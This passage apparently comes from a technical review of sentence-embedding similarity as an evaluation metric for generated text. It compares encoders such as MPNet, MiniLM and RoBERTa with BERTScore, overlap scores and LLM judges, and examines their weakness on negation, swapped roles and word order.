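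*MPNet* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2020) is a variation on BERT. BERT's original training hides about 15% of the words in a text and predicts each of them separately. MPNet predicts the hidden words one after another in random order, and each prediction can draw on the earlier ones. If the last two words of "the task is sentence classification" are hidden and the model has already predicted "sentence", "classification" becomes easier to predict. MPNet also receives the positions of all the hidden words, so its predictions can take into account that exactly two are missing.

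MPNet averaged 87.9 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 86.4 for RoBERTa and 83.1 for BERT at the same size. On the set's only sentence-similarity rating task, however, MPNet scored 91.1 and RoBERTa 91.2, so MPNet's higher average than RoBERTa's came from the other tasks. All these scores were also measured after training on each task, so they can't establish which model makes the better sentence encoder.

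*RoBERTa* is BERT with a better training procedure. all-roberta-large-v1 uses the large version, while all-distilroberta-v1 uses a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa. According to Microsoft's *distilroberta-base*, the smaller model has 82 million parameters, compared with 125 million for RoBERTa-base, and runs about twice as fast. Reimers and Gurevych found almost no difference between BERT and RoBERTa as a basis for sentence embeddings (scores of 74.89 and 74.21 at base size).

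*MiniLM* models are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* lists about 22.7 million parameters for the six-layer encoder, roughly a fifth of MPNet's 110 million. The encoder dates from 2021, but according to Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, it is downloaded well over 200 million times a month, more than any other embedding model on Hugging Face. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* recommends all-mpnet-base-v2 for the best quality among the library's original models and describes all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as five times faster and still good. The page's example code now uses a newer encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

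Differences between these encoders come from their training as well as their underlying models. Training all-mpnet-base-v2 involved matching each text to its pair among 1,024 candidates. Training all-roberta-large-v1 used batches of only 256 pairs, which made each match easier, but ran for four times as many steps.

### What "RoBERTa similarity" can mean

When a paper reports "RoBERTa similarity", the score may come from all-roberta-large-v1, which was trained to compare texts. It may instead come from averaging the token vectors of the original RoBERTa, which was trained only to predict masked words (Hugging Face, *RoBERTa base model*). Or it may be BERTScore, whose designers recommend RoBERTa-large for English. The first two scores are cosines between embeddings of whole texts and the third is an average of token matches, so their values can't be compared.

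The same confusion is possible with MPNet. On Hugging Face, the original model is called microsoft/mpnet-base and the encoder is called sentence-transformers/all-mpnet-base-v2. Many code examples in the Sentence Transformers documentation load the original model because they show how to train it. Someone who copies only the loading step will still get a vector of 768 numbers for each text, and can't tell from the numbers that the contrastive training is missing. A paper should therefore give the encoder's full name. Aynetdinov and Akbik also ask for this, because their results changed with the model.

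### From two texts to a score

Once the evaluator has chosen an encoder, the procedure for each candidate and reference is short:

1. Run each text through the encoder separately to get one vector per token.
2. Average the token vectors of each text. Short texts in a batch contain filler tokens, which the average must leave out.
3. Divide each average by its own length, so that both vectors have length 1.
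4. Take the dot product of the two vectors, which is now their cosine.

The score of a system on $N$ test items is the average of the $N$ cosines. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$, and the candidate and reference for item $k$ are $x_k$ and $y_k$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(x_k),\, e(y_k)\big)$$

Aynetdinov and Akbik's SemScore computes sentence-embedding similarity with the model all-mpnet-base-v2. They used it to compare 12 language models' answers with expert-written answers on 252 instructions, and it ranked the models much as people did.

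Cosines from different encoders are not directly comparable. In one example from the Sentence Transformers documentation, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gives a cosine of 0.61 between a question about the Red Planet and the sentence that answers it, and 0.19 between the same question and a sentence about photosynthesis. In another, Instructor-large gives 0.88 between a question about yams and a passage about yams, and 0.70 between the same question and a passage about American employment law. The irrelevant passage scores higher with Instructor-large than the correct answer does with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is possible because the contrastive loss doesn't fix the level of the cosines. A rule such as "0.7 or above is a good match" therefore makes sense only for a particular encoder and a particular kind of text.

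### Long texts

Like the BERTScore software, an encoder discards everything after its input limit, normally without an error message. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 keeps 256 tokens, which is usually fewer than 200 words, and fewer still when the text contains technical terms that split into several tokens. Two 1,000-word reports with the same first 200 words but opposite conclusions would get a cosine similarity of 1.

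The stated input limits aren't always reliable. The summary of all-distilroberta-v1 gives a limit of 128 tokens, but Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/all-distilroberta-v1*, the card for a model derived from it, gives 512. The developer of the derived model may have raised the limit. An evaluator can check the limit after loading the encoder, but a text that fits may still be longer than any in the training data. For example, all-mpnet-base-v2 accepts 384 tokens, but its contrastive training cut every text at 128.

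The usual solution is to split long texts into sentences or passages (*chunks*) and embed each one. The evaluator then has to decide how to combine the results:

- **Average the chunk vectors** of each text and take one cosine. This covers the whole text, but a ten-word chunk at the end counts as much as a full one unless the evaluator weights the chunks by length.
- **Find the best match** in the candidate for each chunk of the reference and average those cosines. This is BERTScore's recall with passages in place of words, and a low value shows which part of the reference is missing from the candidate.
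- **Compare chunks in order**, first with first and second with second. One extra sentence near the start can put all the later pairs out of step.

The first two methods ignore the order of the chunks. If the evaluator embeds a candidate's sentences one at a time, shuffling them does not change the score, and the same is true of Lin's version of ROUGE-L for several sentences. If the evaluator embeds the whole text at once, the order may affect the vector. Evaluators who chose sentence embeddings out of concern for coherence therefore lose much of the reason for using them if they split the text into single sentences.

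Embedding passages of several sentences is a compromise. The encoder processes the sentences in a passage together, so a broken link between them could lower the score, but links between passages still have no effect.

### Which texts to compare, and with how many encoders

Most evaluators compare the candidate with a reference, but the same calculation works for any two texts. Comparing a summary with its source document shows whether the two are about the same subject, though a summary that copies the source's opening paragraph will also score high. Comparing several outputs of one model with each other measures how varied they are, but not whether they are correct, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will have an average cosine close to 1.

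*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* uses the same set of encoders for two comparisons. In its memorization test, it gave each language model the first 40% of a text and compared the model's continuation with the real one. In a second test, it asked each model to explain in its own words the concept a dataset labels, such as toxicity, and compared the explanation with the dataset's definition. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset). The memorization scores were not positively related to accuracy.

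For the definitions, the paper averaged the cosine similarities from six encoders, including MiniLM and MPNet, so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. The correlation between every two encoders was above 0.88, so one encoder would have given similar results for this purpose. Small differences between encoders could still change the order of two candidates of nearly equal quality.

A plain average of several encoders' cosine similarities gives the most influence to the encoder whose scores vary most. An evaluator can prevent this by first putting each encoder's scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the encoders make, and encoders trained on the same pairs, such as the "all-" models, may well share mistakes.

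### How the cosine relates to BERTScore

With average pooling, sentence-embedding similarity and BERTScore both start from token vectors and differ in how they combine them.

Suppose the reference has token vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$ with average $\bar{r}$, and the candidate has token vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$ with average $\bar{c}$. Multiplying out the two averages gives

$$\cos(\bar{r}, \bar{c}) = \frac{\bar{r}\cdot\bar{c}}{\|\bar{r}\|\,\|\bar{c}\|} = \frac{\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_i \cdot c_j}{\|\bar{r}\|\,\|\bar{c}\|}$$

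The numerator is the average dot product over all $mn$ token pairs. If the token vectors have length 1, as in BERTScore, these dot products are the entries in BERTScore's similarity table. BERTScore uses only the largest entry in each row or column, while the cosine uses every entry, including those for unrelated words.

The denominator corrects for how varied each text's tokens are. The squared length of $\bar{r}$ is the average dot product between pairs of the reference's token vectors, so a text with very different tokens has a short average vector. The cosine therefore measures how similar the tokens are across the two texts, relative to how similar they are within each text.

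In practice the two scores also use different vectors. The sentence encoder has had contrastive training, and it usually averages token vectors without first scaling them to length 1, so tokens with longer vectors count for more. Holding the vectors fixed isolates the effect of the formulas. Take a reference with just two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and four possible candidates:

| Candidate's token vectors | BERTScore F1 | Cosine of the averages |
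|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) twice | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| (0, 1), then (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) nine times, then (0, 1) | 1 | 0.781 |
| (0.707, 0.707) twice | 0.707 | 1 |

The first candidate contains one of the reference's two tokens and omits the other. Its BERTScore precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.667. The average token vectors are (0.5, 0.5) for the reference and (1, 0) for the candidate. Their dot product is 0.5 and their lengths are 0.707 and 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 / 0.707 = 0.707. The omission lowers both scores by similar amounts.

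BERTScore and the cosine between average token vectors disagree on the third and fourth candidates. BERTScore gives the third a perfect score despite its eight extra copies of (1, 0), because they can all match the same reference token. The cosine falls because the repetition pulls the average towards (1, 0). In the fourth candidate, no token exactly matches either reference token, but the cosine is 1 because its average points in the same direction as the reference's. Since very different sets of tokens can have the same average, pooling can hide a wrong detail if the other tokens offset it, while BERTScore would record an imperfect match for that token.

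The second candidate has the reference's tokens in reverse order, and both scores are 1. Reordering token vectors changes neither their average nor their best matches, so pooling can't detect that "hepatic glucose output lowers metformin" reverses cause and effect. If a sentence encoder gives this sentence a lower score than a true paraphrase, the new order must have changed the token vectors before pooling. BERTScore's contextual embeddings can change in the same way.

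Sentence encoders could still be more sensitive to word order than BERTScore, because contrastive training changes how the token vectors depend on context. But training increases this sensitivity only if finding the right partner requires word order. Vocabulary is enough when the alternatives are about other subjects, as the sentence about Paris was for the question about Berlin. An encoder would learn much more about order from a batch that contained both the metformin sentence and its reversal as possible partners for the same text, but random sampling from a billion pairs will rarely produce such a batch.

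## Agreement with human judgement: sentence embeddings against BERTScore

Aynetdinov and Akbik make the strongest case for replacing overlap scores with sentence embeddings. They argue for SemScore, the cosine between the all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings of candidate and reference. In their example, a language model was asked for examples of what people say when someone arrives safely. It answered "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues", and the reference was "Glad you made it safe and sound". A human rater gave the answer the top grade, but its ROUGE-L was only 0.143 because the two sentences share only the word "you".

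### Twelve models with grades from A to D

The study's 252 instructions range from blog posts to coding and logic problems. An earlier project had supplied expert-written reference answers and graded the output of eight versions of GPT-3. Aynetdinov and Akbik graded four more models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA, and Alpaca, which is LLaMA with extra training in following instructions. An A meant a valid and satisfying answer, and a D meant an irrelevant or invalid one. They converted the grades to numbers, averaged them for each model, and compared these averages with each model's average on several automatic scores:

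| Score | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| LLM judge (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) | 0.840 | 0.911 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 |
| BLEU | 0.667 | 0.865 |
| DiscoScore | 0.364 | 0.583 |

SemScore correlated most strongly with human judgement on both coefficients. Its encoder is also much smaller than the model used for BERTScore in this study (12 layers against 48), and SemScore needs no prompt or paid access to a commercial model.

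### A lead of one pair

Twelve models make 66 pairs. SemScore puts 62 of them in the same order as the human grades, and BERTScore 61. Both metrics misorder the same four pairs. BERTScore also ranks text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, above GPT-4, whereas the graders put GPT-4 first. This one pair accounts for the whole difference in tau.

The published rankings also make it possible to count the mistakes by type of pair:

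| Pairs of models | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 pairs | 4 wrong | 5 wrong | 7 wrong |
| The 6 pairs among the four best models | 2 wrong | 3 wrong | 4 wrong |
| The 34 pairs in which one team graded both models | 0 wrong | 0 wrong | 0 wrong |
| The 32 pairs in which different teams graded the two models | 4 wrong | 5 wrong | 7 wrong |

All three scores, including ROUGE-L, order every pair of models correctly when the same team graded both. They make mistakes only when one model's grades come from the earlier project and the other's from Aynetdinov and Akbik. One person did most of the new grading and a second checked a sample; their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63 (kappa). Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore come from differences between graders, possibly including the one on the only pair that SemScore and BERTScore order differently.

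Another possibility is that the scores undervalue chat models. The graders ranked GPT-3.5 second, but SemScore and BERTScore both rank it fourth, perhaps because GPT-3.5 writes in a different style from the references.

Among the four best models, BERTScore does no better than guessing and SemScore gets one more pair right. The study therefore provides little evidence about comparisons between good models. Its strongest model, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and current models may often write better answers than the references. Oliva and colleagues cite a study of news summaries where this had already happened with GPT-3. People preferred its summaries, and reference-based scores tended to rank systems in the opposite order to people.

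SemScore leads on Pearson's r, which isn't calculated by counting pairs. But two of the models, the original GPT-3 and LLaMA, weren't trained to follow instructions and got very low grades. Outliers like these inflate r, which helps explain why ROUGE-L's r is as high as 0.933.

Aynetdinov and Akbik also break down the results for their four added models into 15 groups of instructions, named after apps and websites. SemScore and BERTScore have identical correlations in 13 of the groups. SemScore's is higher on the Twitter tasks (1 against 0.667), and BERTScore's is higher on the tasks for Overleaf, an editor for scientific papers (1 against 0.333). Four models make only six pairs, so SemScore leads by ordering one more pair the way humans did, and BERTScore by ordering two more.

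### The encoder and the formula

SemScore and BERTScore differ in both their model and their formula. To separate the two, Aynetdinov and Akbik computed SemScore again with DeBERTa, the model they had used for BERTScore:

| Model | How it compares the texts | Tau | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet encoder | Cosine of averaged vectors (SemScore) | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| DeBERTa | Cosine of averaged vectors | 0.870 | 0.929 |
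| DeBERTa | Token matching (BERTScore) | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| DeBERTa | Cosine of the opening markers' vectors | 0.756 | 0.892 |

With the same model, averaging has a higher tau than BERTScore but a lower r. The difference in tau is even smaller than before. Four wrong pairs and one tie would give a tau of 0.870, so averaging beats BERTScore by half a pair. The opening marker's vector does worse on both coefficients, as it did when Reimers and Gurevych tested BERT.

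Changing the encoder raised r more than changing the formula did. Replacing DeBERTa with the MPNet encoder raised r from 0.929 to 0.970, while replacing averaging with token matching raised it only to 0.944. SemScore's advantage may therefore come more from contrastive training than from using one vector per text, but twelve models are too few to be sure.

### Did coherence affect the grades?

DiscoScore, a BERT-based score designed to measure whether the sentences of a text connect, had the lowest tau. It put 21 of the 66 pairs in the wrong order and ranked Alpaca first, although the graders had placed it seventh. This suggests that coherence was not a large part of what the graders rewarded.

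DiscoScore may be a poor measure of coherence, so its failure doesn't prove that the graders ignored coherence. But they graded whether an answer did what the instruction asked, and some instructions call for a list of words or a few lines of code, which have no argument to follow. SemScore's high correlation with the grades is evidence that it gives suitable answers higher scores, but the study doesn't show that coherence explains this.

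The study also does not measure agreement on individual answers. The five sample answers that Aynetdinov and Akbik print suggest that it could be much weaker. SemScore gives its highest value, 0.913, to an answer graded B, which lists a television series' genres and includes an extra one. Two answers graded A, a social media post and a Python loop, get 0.722 and 0.49. BERTScore also ranks the B answer first.

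### Which comment is the odd one out?

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) tested similarity scores on individual texts of about 140 words. The texts were notes on pupils' mathematical reasoning in four lessons and feedback on 18 student essays. Teachers wrote most of them, and language models wrote the rest. Experienced teachers read three texts at a time about the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others. Ten mathematics educators made 640 of these choices, and seven English teachers made 458.

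People find such choices easier than rating similarity on a scale. The similarity of two texts can also be calculated from the choices, as the share of groups containing both texts in which the expert picked the third. Nam and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation of these similarities with those from BLEU, topic models, LLM judges and 16 embedding models, but they didn't test BERTScore.

In the version of *IDEAlign* published in March 2026, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) used a different measure, the Hellinger distance between a method's guesses and the experts' choices. It runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1. The table gives the correlations from the first version and the distances from the second:

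| Method | Correlation, feedback | Correlation, maths notes | Distance, feedback | Distance, maths notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.484 | 0.650 |
| MiniLM, 6 layers | 0.489 | 0.094 | 0.482 | 0.652 |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | 0.428 | 0.116 | 0.481 | 0.652 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.195 | 0.012 | 0.489 | 0.652 |
| OpenAI's cpt-text-large | 0.563 | 0.071 | 0.482 | 0.652 |
| BLEU | 0.373 | 0.360 | 0.449 | 0.650 |
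| GPT-4.1, rating pairs | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.618 | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.541 |
| Equal chances for all three texts | | | 0.493 | 0.650 |

The first version reports that LLM judges' rank correlations were 9–30% higher than those of lexical and vector-based measures. The second reports an improvement of 11–18%, measured by distance. Neither range reflects how badly the encoders did on the maths notes, where GPT-4.1's correlation was about five times that of MPNet, the highest of the 16. The 30% roughly fits a comparison with the best topic model, which reached 0.518.

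The distances look even worse for the encoders, since on the maths notes they are no better than giving all three texts equal chances. But this is largely a result of how Nam and colleagues turned cosines into guesses. For texts A, B and C, their formula simplifies to

$$\hat{P}(A \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{\text{sim}(B,C)}{\text{sim}(A,B)+\text{sim}(A,C)+\text{sim}(B,C)}$$

Suppose B and C have a cosine of 0.80, and A has cosines of 0.75 and 0.70 with them. The encoder has identified A as the odd one out, but the formula gives A a probability of only 0.80 / 2.25, or 0.356. If the expert also picked A, the Hellinger distance is

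$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{0.356}} = 0.635$$

Giving each text an equal chance would give 0.650, so even an encoder that identified the right text every time would hardly improve on that if its cosines were this close together. The formula depends heavily on the general level of an encoder's cosines, which contrastive training doesn't determine. An LLM judge avoids this problem because it selects one text each time.

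(The figure of 0.650 is also exactly what equal chances give when the experts' choice is certain. Each group of maths notes therefore seems to have had only one expert's answer, or a unanimous one, which leaves no way to see how often experts would have disagreed about the same group.)

Rank correlations are a fairer test of the encoders because they depend only on the order of the scores. On essay feedback, MPNet and MiniLM correlated moderately with the teachers' judgements, and more strongly than BLEU did. On the maths notes, the two models had almost no correlation with the experts' judgements, and BLEU did better than all 16 embedding models.

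Part of the LLM judge's advantage comes from the form of the task. When GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of two texts, which is closer to what an encoder does, its correlation on essay feedback fell to 0.555, slightly below the best encoder's 0.563. On the maths notes, it was still far ahead of the best encoder. The judge's prompt also specified which kind of similarity mattered, which cosine similarity has no way to do.

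MPNet, MiniLM and Sentence-BERT have short input limits, so Nam and colleagues embedded each sentence separately and averaged the results. This could have lost information about how the sentences connect. But models that embedded the whole text at once, such as ModernBERT and cpt-text-large, did no better on the maths notes.

Nam and colleagues suspected that the encoders were responding to style. They rewrote the two maths notes with the lowest average similarity more formally, without changing the content. The similarity rose by 68% with MPNet and by 82% with the 12-layer MiniLM, but by only 5% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and it fell by 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. The test covered only two texts, and percentages exaggerate changes from a low starting value, but style may plausibly explain at least some of the encoders' mistakes.

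### Feedback points, legal solutions and medical answers

More recent studies compare scores item by item, and they disagree about which kind of score does best. Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*, divided feedback on college essays into single points, such as a request for more sensory detail. Two graduate students rated 120 pairs of points from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent). These are the Pearson correlations with their average rating:

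| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Word-overlap scores | Below 0.1 |
| BERTScore, MPNet and MiniLM | Below 0.3 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with a prefix added to each text | Up to 0.67 |
| LLM judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 0.81 |

The popular sentence encoders and BERTScore all did badly here, and the encoders had no clear advantage. Changing to a newer encoder at least doubled the correlation, which again suggests that the choice of encoder matters more than whether it produces one vector per text or one per token. The judge's correlation with the raters' average, 0.81, is higher than the correlation between the two raters, 0.76. This is possible because averaging two people's ratings reduces random error.

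These feedback points are short, though, and the criticism of overlap scores is about long technical text. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with written solutions to German law cases. A solution has to state the relevant legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. Nagl and colleagues note that fluent writing can hide a missing step. If embeddings detect broken arguments that word overlap misses, the difference should show up in the scores for these solutions.

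For each of 15 cases, reviewers graded one solution by a person, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. Three people graded every solution without knowing who or what had written it. The grades correlated with the automatic scores as follows:

| Method | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.76 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.70 |
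| ROUGE | 0.68 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.32 |

Critics of overlap scores would predict the opposite. Length is one likely reason, because the grades depend on the entire solution but many encoders truncate long texts. BLEU's brevity penalty and ROUGE's recall also lower the scores of short solutions, which may have left out required steps. A good legal answer uses the correct legal terms, so shared vocabulary may be a fairly reliable sign of quality in this field.

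With only 45 solutions, the correlations are very uncertain, with rough 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.56 for sentence embeddings and 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU. The mix of authors could also have raised some correlations. For example, if the language models' solutions were both longer and better than the students', any score that favours length would tend to agree with human judgement. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sentence embeddings are generally the safer choice for technical writing.

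Two other studies indicate that BERTScore is easy to beat in some settings, though neither gives a figure for sentence embeddings. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with physicians' scores for single answers, compared with 0.36 for BLEU, 0.33 for ROUGE-L and 0.76 for GPT-4 as a judge. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests questions that require local knowledge, BERTScore ranked whole systems less accurately than BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both had correlations above 0.85 on text questions.

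### Comparing instructions instead of answers

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to favour plain word counts. The goal was to have small language models pick the best of four answers to an instruction. In their method, a model infers the instruction from each answer, and the answer scores higher the closer the inferred instruction is to the real one.

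The method needs some way to compare the two instructions, and Wang and colleagues tried several. These are the average shares of cases in which four small models picked the right answer, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time:

| How the two instructions are compared | Right answer picked |
|---|---|
| F1 on single words | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Similarity rating from a larger language model (Qwen3-32B) | 31.8% |
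| Cosine of RoBERTa-large embeddings | 27.7% |

Word-level F1 and BERTScore differed only a little, and BERTScore was slightly ahead for one of the four models. Cosine similarity between RoBERTa embeddings was barely better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues suggest that exact words matter more in instructions than in most texts. For example, a request for three causes of the French Revolution is close in meaning to a request for an overview of the Revolution that focuses on its causes, but an answer to one is a poor answer to the other. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" also have similar embeddings, but swapping them in an instruction changes the task. Instructions are also short, so one different word has a large effect on F1.

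Comparing a candidate with a reference is a different task, because two good answers can use different words. The instruction test also does not measure coherence, because it compares only the instructions, not the answers.

A simpler explanation for the embeddings' poor result is that Wang and colleagues used the original RoBERTa-large, which has no contrastive training and whose vectors tend to be close together whatever the text. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 in RoBERTa-large's vector space for every model it tested, despite low word overlap, and interprets them as near-perfect alignment. The same answers had average BERTScores of 0.833 to 0.848. If those scores come from the default English model without rescaling, they are barely above the average of about 0.83 for unrelated sentences, so the high cosines probably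 aren't a sign of good answers either. A sentence encoder such as all-roberta-large-v1 might compare instructions much better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

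## What sentence embeddings miss

A contradiction can look more like the reference than a good paraphrase does, because one word is often enough to reverse a claim, while a paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. The encoder therefore has to learn which small differences matter.

### Negation

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations. A 44-word sentence states that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, the original has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a version that says "may very well be available" and 0.98 to one that says "may not be available". The negated version scores higher, probably because it adds one word instead of two.

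One pair is weak evidence, but other tests give similar results. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares harmless insertions with inserted negations and reports that some encoders couldn't distinguish them.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and had a program negate the first sentence of each pair. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the cosines with the first sentence:

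| Encoder | Paraphrase | Negated version |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders tried on this example scored the negated version higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. The example is harder than most. Across all pairs that people rated above 0.8, newer encoders scored the paraphrase higher 77% of the time on average.

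The scale people used to rate sentence similarity may be part of the problem. On the usual scale, 0 means different topics, 0.2 means the same topic without equivalence, and 1 means full equivalence. There is no separate level for contradiction, so an encoder's scores can match the human ratings well by tracking the topic.

Cao's repair leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each entry of the embedding counts. It needs a set of texts, each with a paraphrase and a negated version. For each entry $k$, Cao calculates how much it contributes to the paraphrase's cosine minus the negated version's cosine, and averages this over the set to get $\bar{v}_k$. The entry's weight is

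$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar{v}_i}}$$

where a larger $a$ favours the useful entries more strongly. Suppose an embedding had just three entries, for topic, negation and style. Let the text be (3, 1, 1), its paraphrase (3, 1, −1) and its negated version (3, −1, 1). Both cosines with the text are 0.82. Doubling the middle entry of every vector raises the paraphrase's cosine to 0.86 and lowers the negated version's to 0.43.

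Real entries don't have such clearly defined roles, and the gains are smaller. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on two tests. In the simple test, the encoder chooses between a paraphrase and a negated sentence. In the harder one, it chooses among three sentences that combine negations with antonyms, where "not" plus an opposite word can restore the original meaning.

| Encoder | Simple test | After re-weighting | Harder test | After re-weighting |
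|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 32.1 | 45.7 |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 35.5 | 47.3 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 83.6 | 89.3 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | | 33.3 | |

On the harder test, the MPNet and RoBERTa encoders did no better than guessing, and they stayed below 50% even with 1,000 training examples. Switching to the newer encoder helped more than re-weighting the old ones. Re-weighting for simple negation lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings, but only by about one point out of 100.

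### How much of this is shared wording?

Unlike a paraphrase, a negated sentence keeps nearly all the original words, so tests that compare the two mix the effect of meaning with the effect of wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated these effects by giving each original sentence four kinds of variant, which either agreed with it or contradicted it, in either similar or different words.

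Frias reports the probability that an agreeing sentence scores higher than a contradicting one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the contradictions used similar words and the agreements used different ones, this probability was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning every contradiction scored higher than every agreement. When both used similar words, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Good encoders can detect a reversal of meaning, but a change of vocabulary can easily outweigh it, as Hanna and Bojar found with BERTScore.

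The study has only ten pairs of each kind per task, and one language model generated the texts for a single project. Its unmatched comparison is still the more relevant one for evaluators, because they can't control how closely candidates follow the reference's wording. They may have to compare a wrong answer that borrows the reference's phrases with a right answer that doesn't.

### Swapped roles and other small changes

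*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of errors. It starts from two paraphrases, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and "The snake bites the tiger". One model turns the second sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. A rule then swaps the snake and the tiger in the graph, and another model turns the graph back into a sentence, "The tiger bites the snake".

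This false version is called a *foil*. Other rules negate a statement, replace a word with its antonym, remove a detail or substitute a more general word. A separate model checks the foils and keeps only those it classifies as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of them and agreed that almost all differed in meaning from the original.

An encoder fails if it places the original at least as close to the foil as to the true paraphrase. Across the encoders tested, the failure rates were:

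| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | 20.8% |
| Missing detail | 10.3% |
| More general word | 8.7% |

The last two rates may be low because the filter removed the subtler foils. The two people also rated 34% to 45% of the foils as less fluent than the original. Awkward wording could lower a foil's cosine regardless of its meaning, so the same errors might be harder to catch in fluent text.

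Again, the result depended on the paraphrases. One set shared 90% of its distinct words with the originals on average, and the other, written by ChatGPT, shared only 40%:

| Encoder | Correct, similar wording | Correct, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3% | 70.5% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 93.2% | 55.7% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |

The MiniLM encoder looks slightly better than MPNet in the first column but is barely better than guessing in the second. General rankings don't predict these results well either. Of the 29 encoders tested, the one ranked highest on MTEB, a large embedding benchmark, came 19th here.

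The errors that are hardest to detect vary by test. *ALEE* (2026), which applies similar changes in many languages, found that negation was consistently the easiest to detect. Frias's audit of a working system found that changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", were the most poorly detected. BERTScore also has trouble with changed quantities. An evaluator who tests only for negation therefore can't assume that the other errors are covered.

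### Word order

The scrambled metformin sentence would probably do well with some sentence encoders too. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, had a language model write sentences around 1,200 chosen words and then vary them in several ways. They report average angles between sentence embeddings, which convert to these cosines:

| Change to the sentence | SBERT | SimCSE |
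|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Words jumbled | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Active voice changed to passive | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Turned into a question | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Negated | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Turned into an exclamation | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Paraphrased | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Both encoders score jumbled versions of a sentence as much closer to the original than true paraphrases. The SBERT encoder here outputs vectors of 384 numbers, like the MiniLM encoders. The jumbled versions range from complete shuffles to swaps of one or two words, so complete shuffles alone would presumably score lower. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) also found that five older encoders struggled to detect swapped words.

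Sentence embeddings may contain more information about word order than cosine similarity reflects. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier to tell from an embedding whether a text had been shuffled. With an MPNet encoder, the classifier was 89.6% accurate on short questions and 99.8% accurate on news articles. However, the shuffling program also removed punctuation, so the classifier may have been detecting missing punctuation unless the unshuffled texts had theirs removed too.

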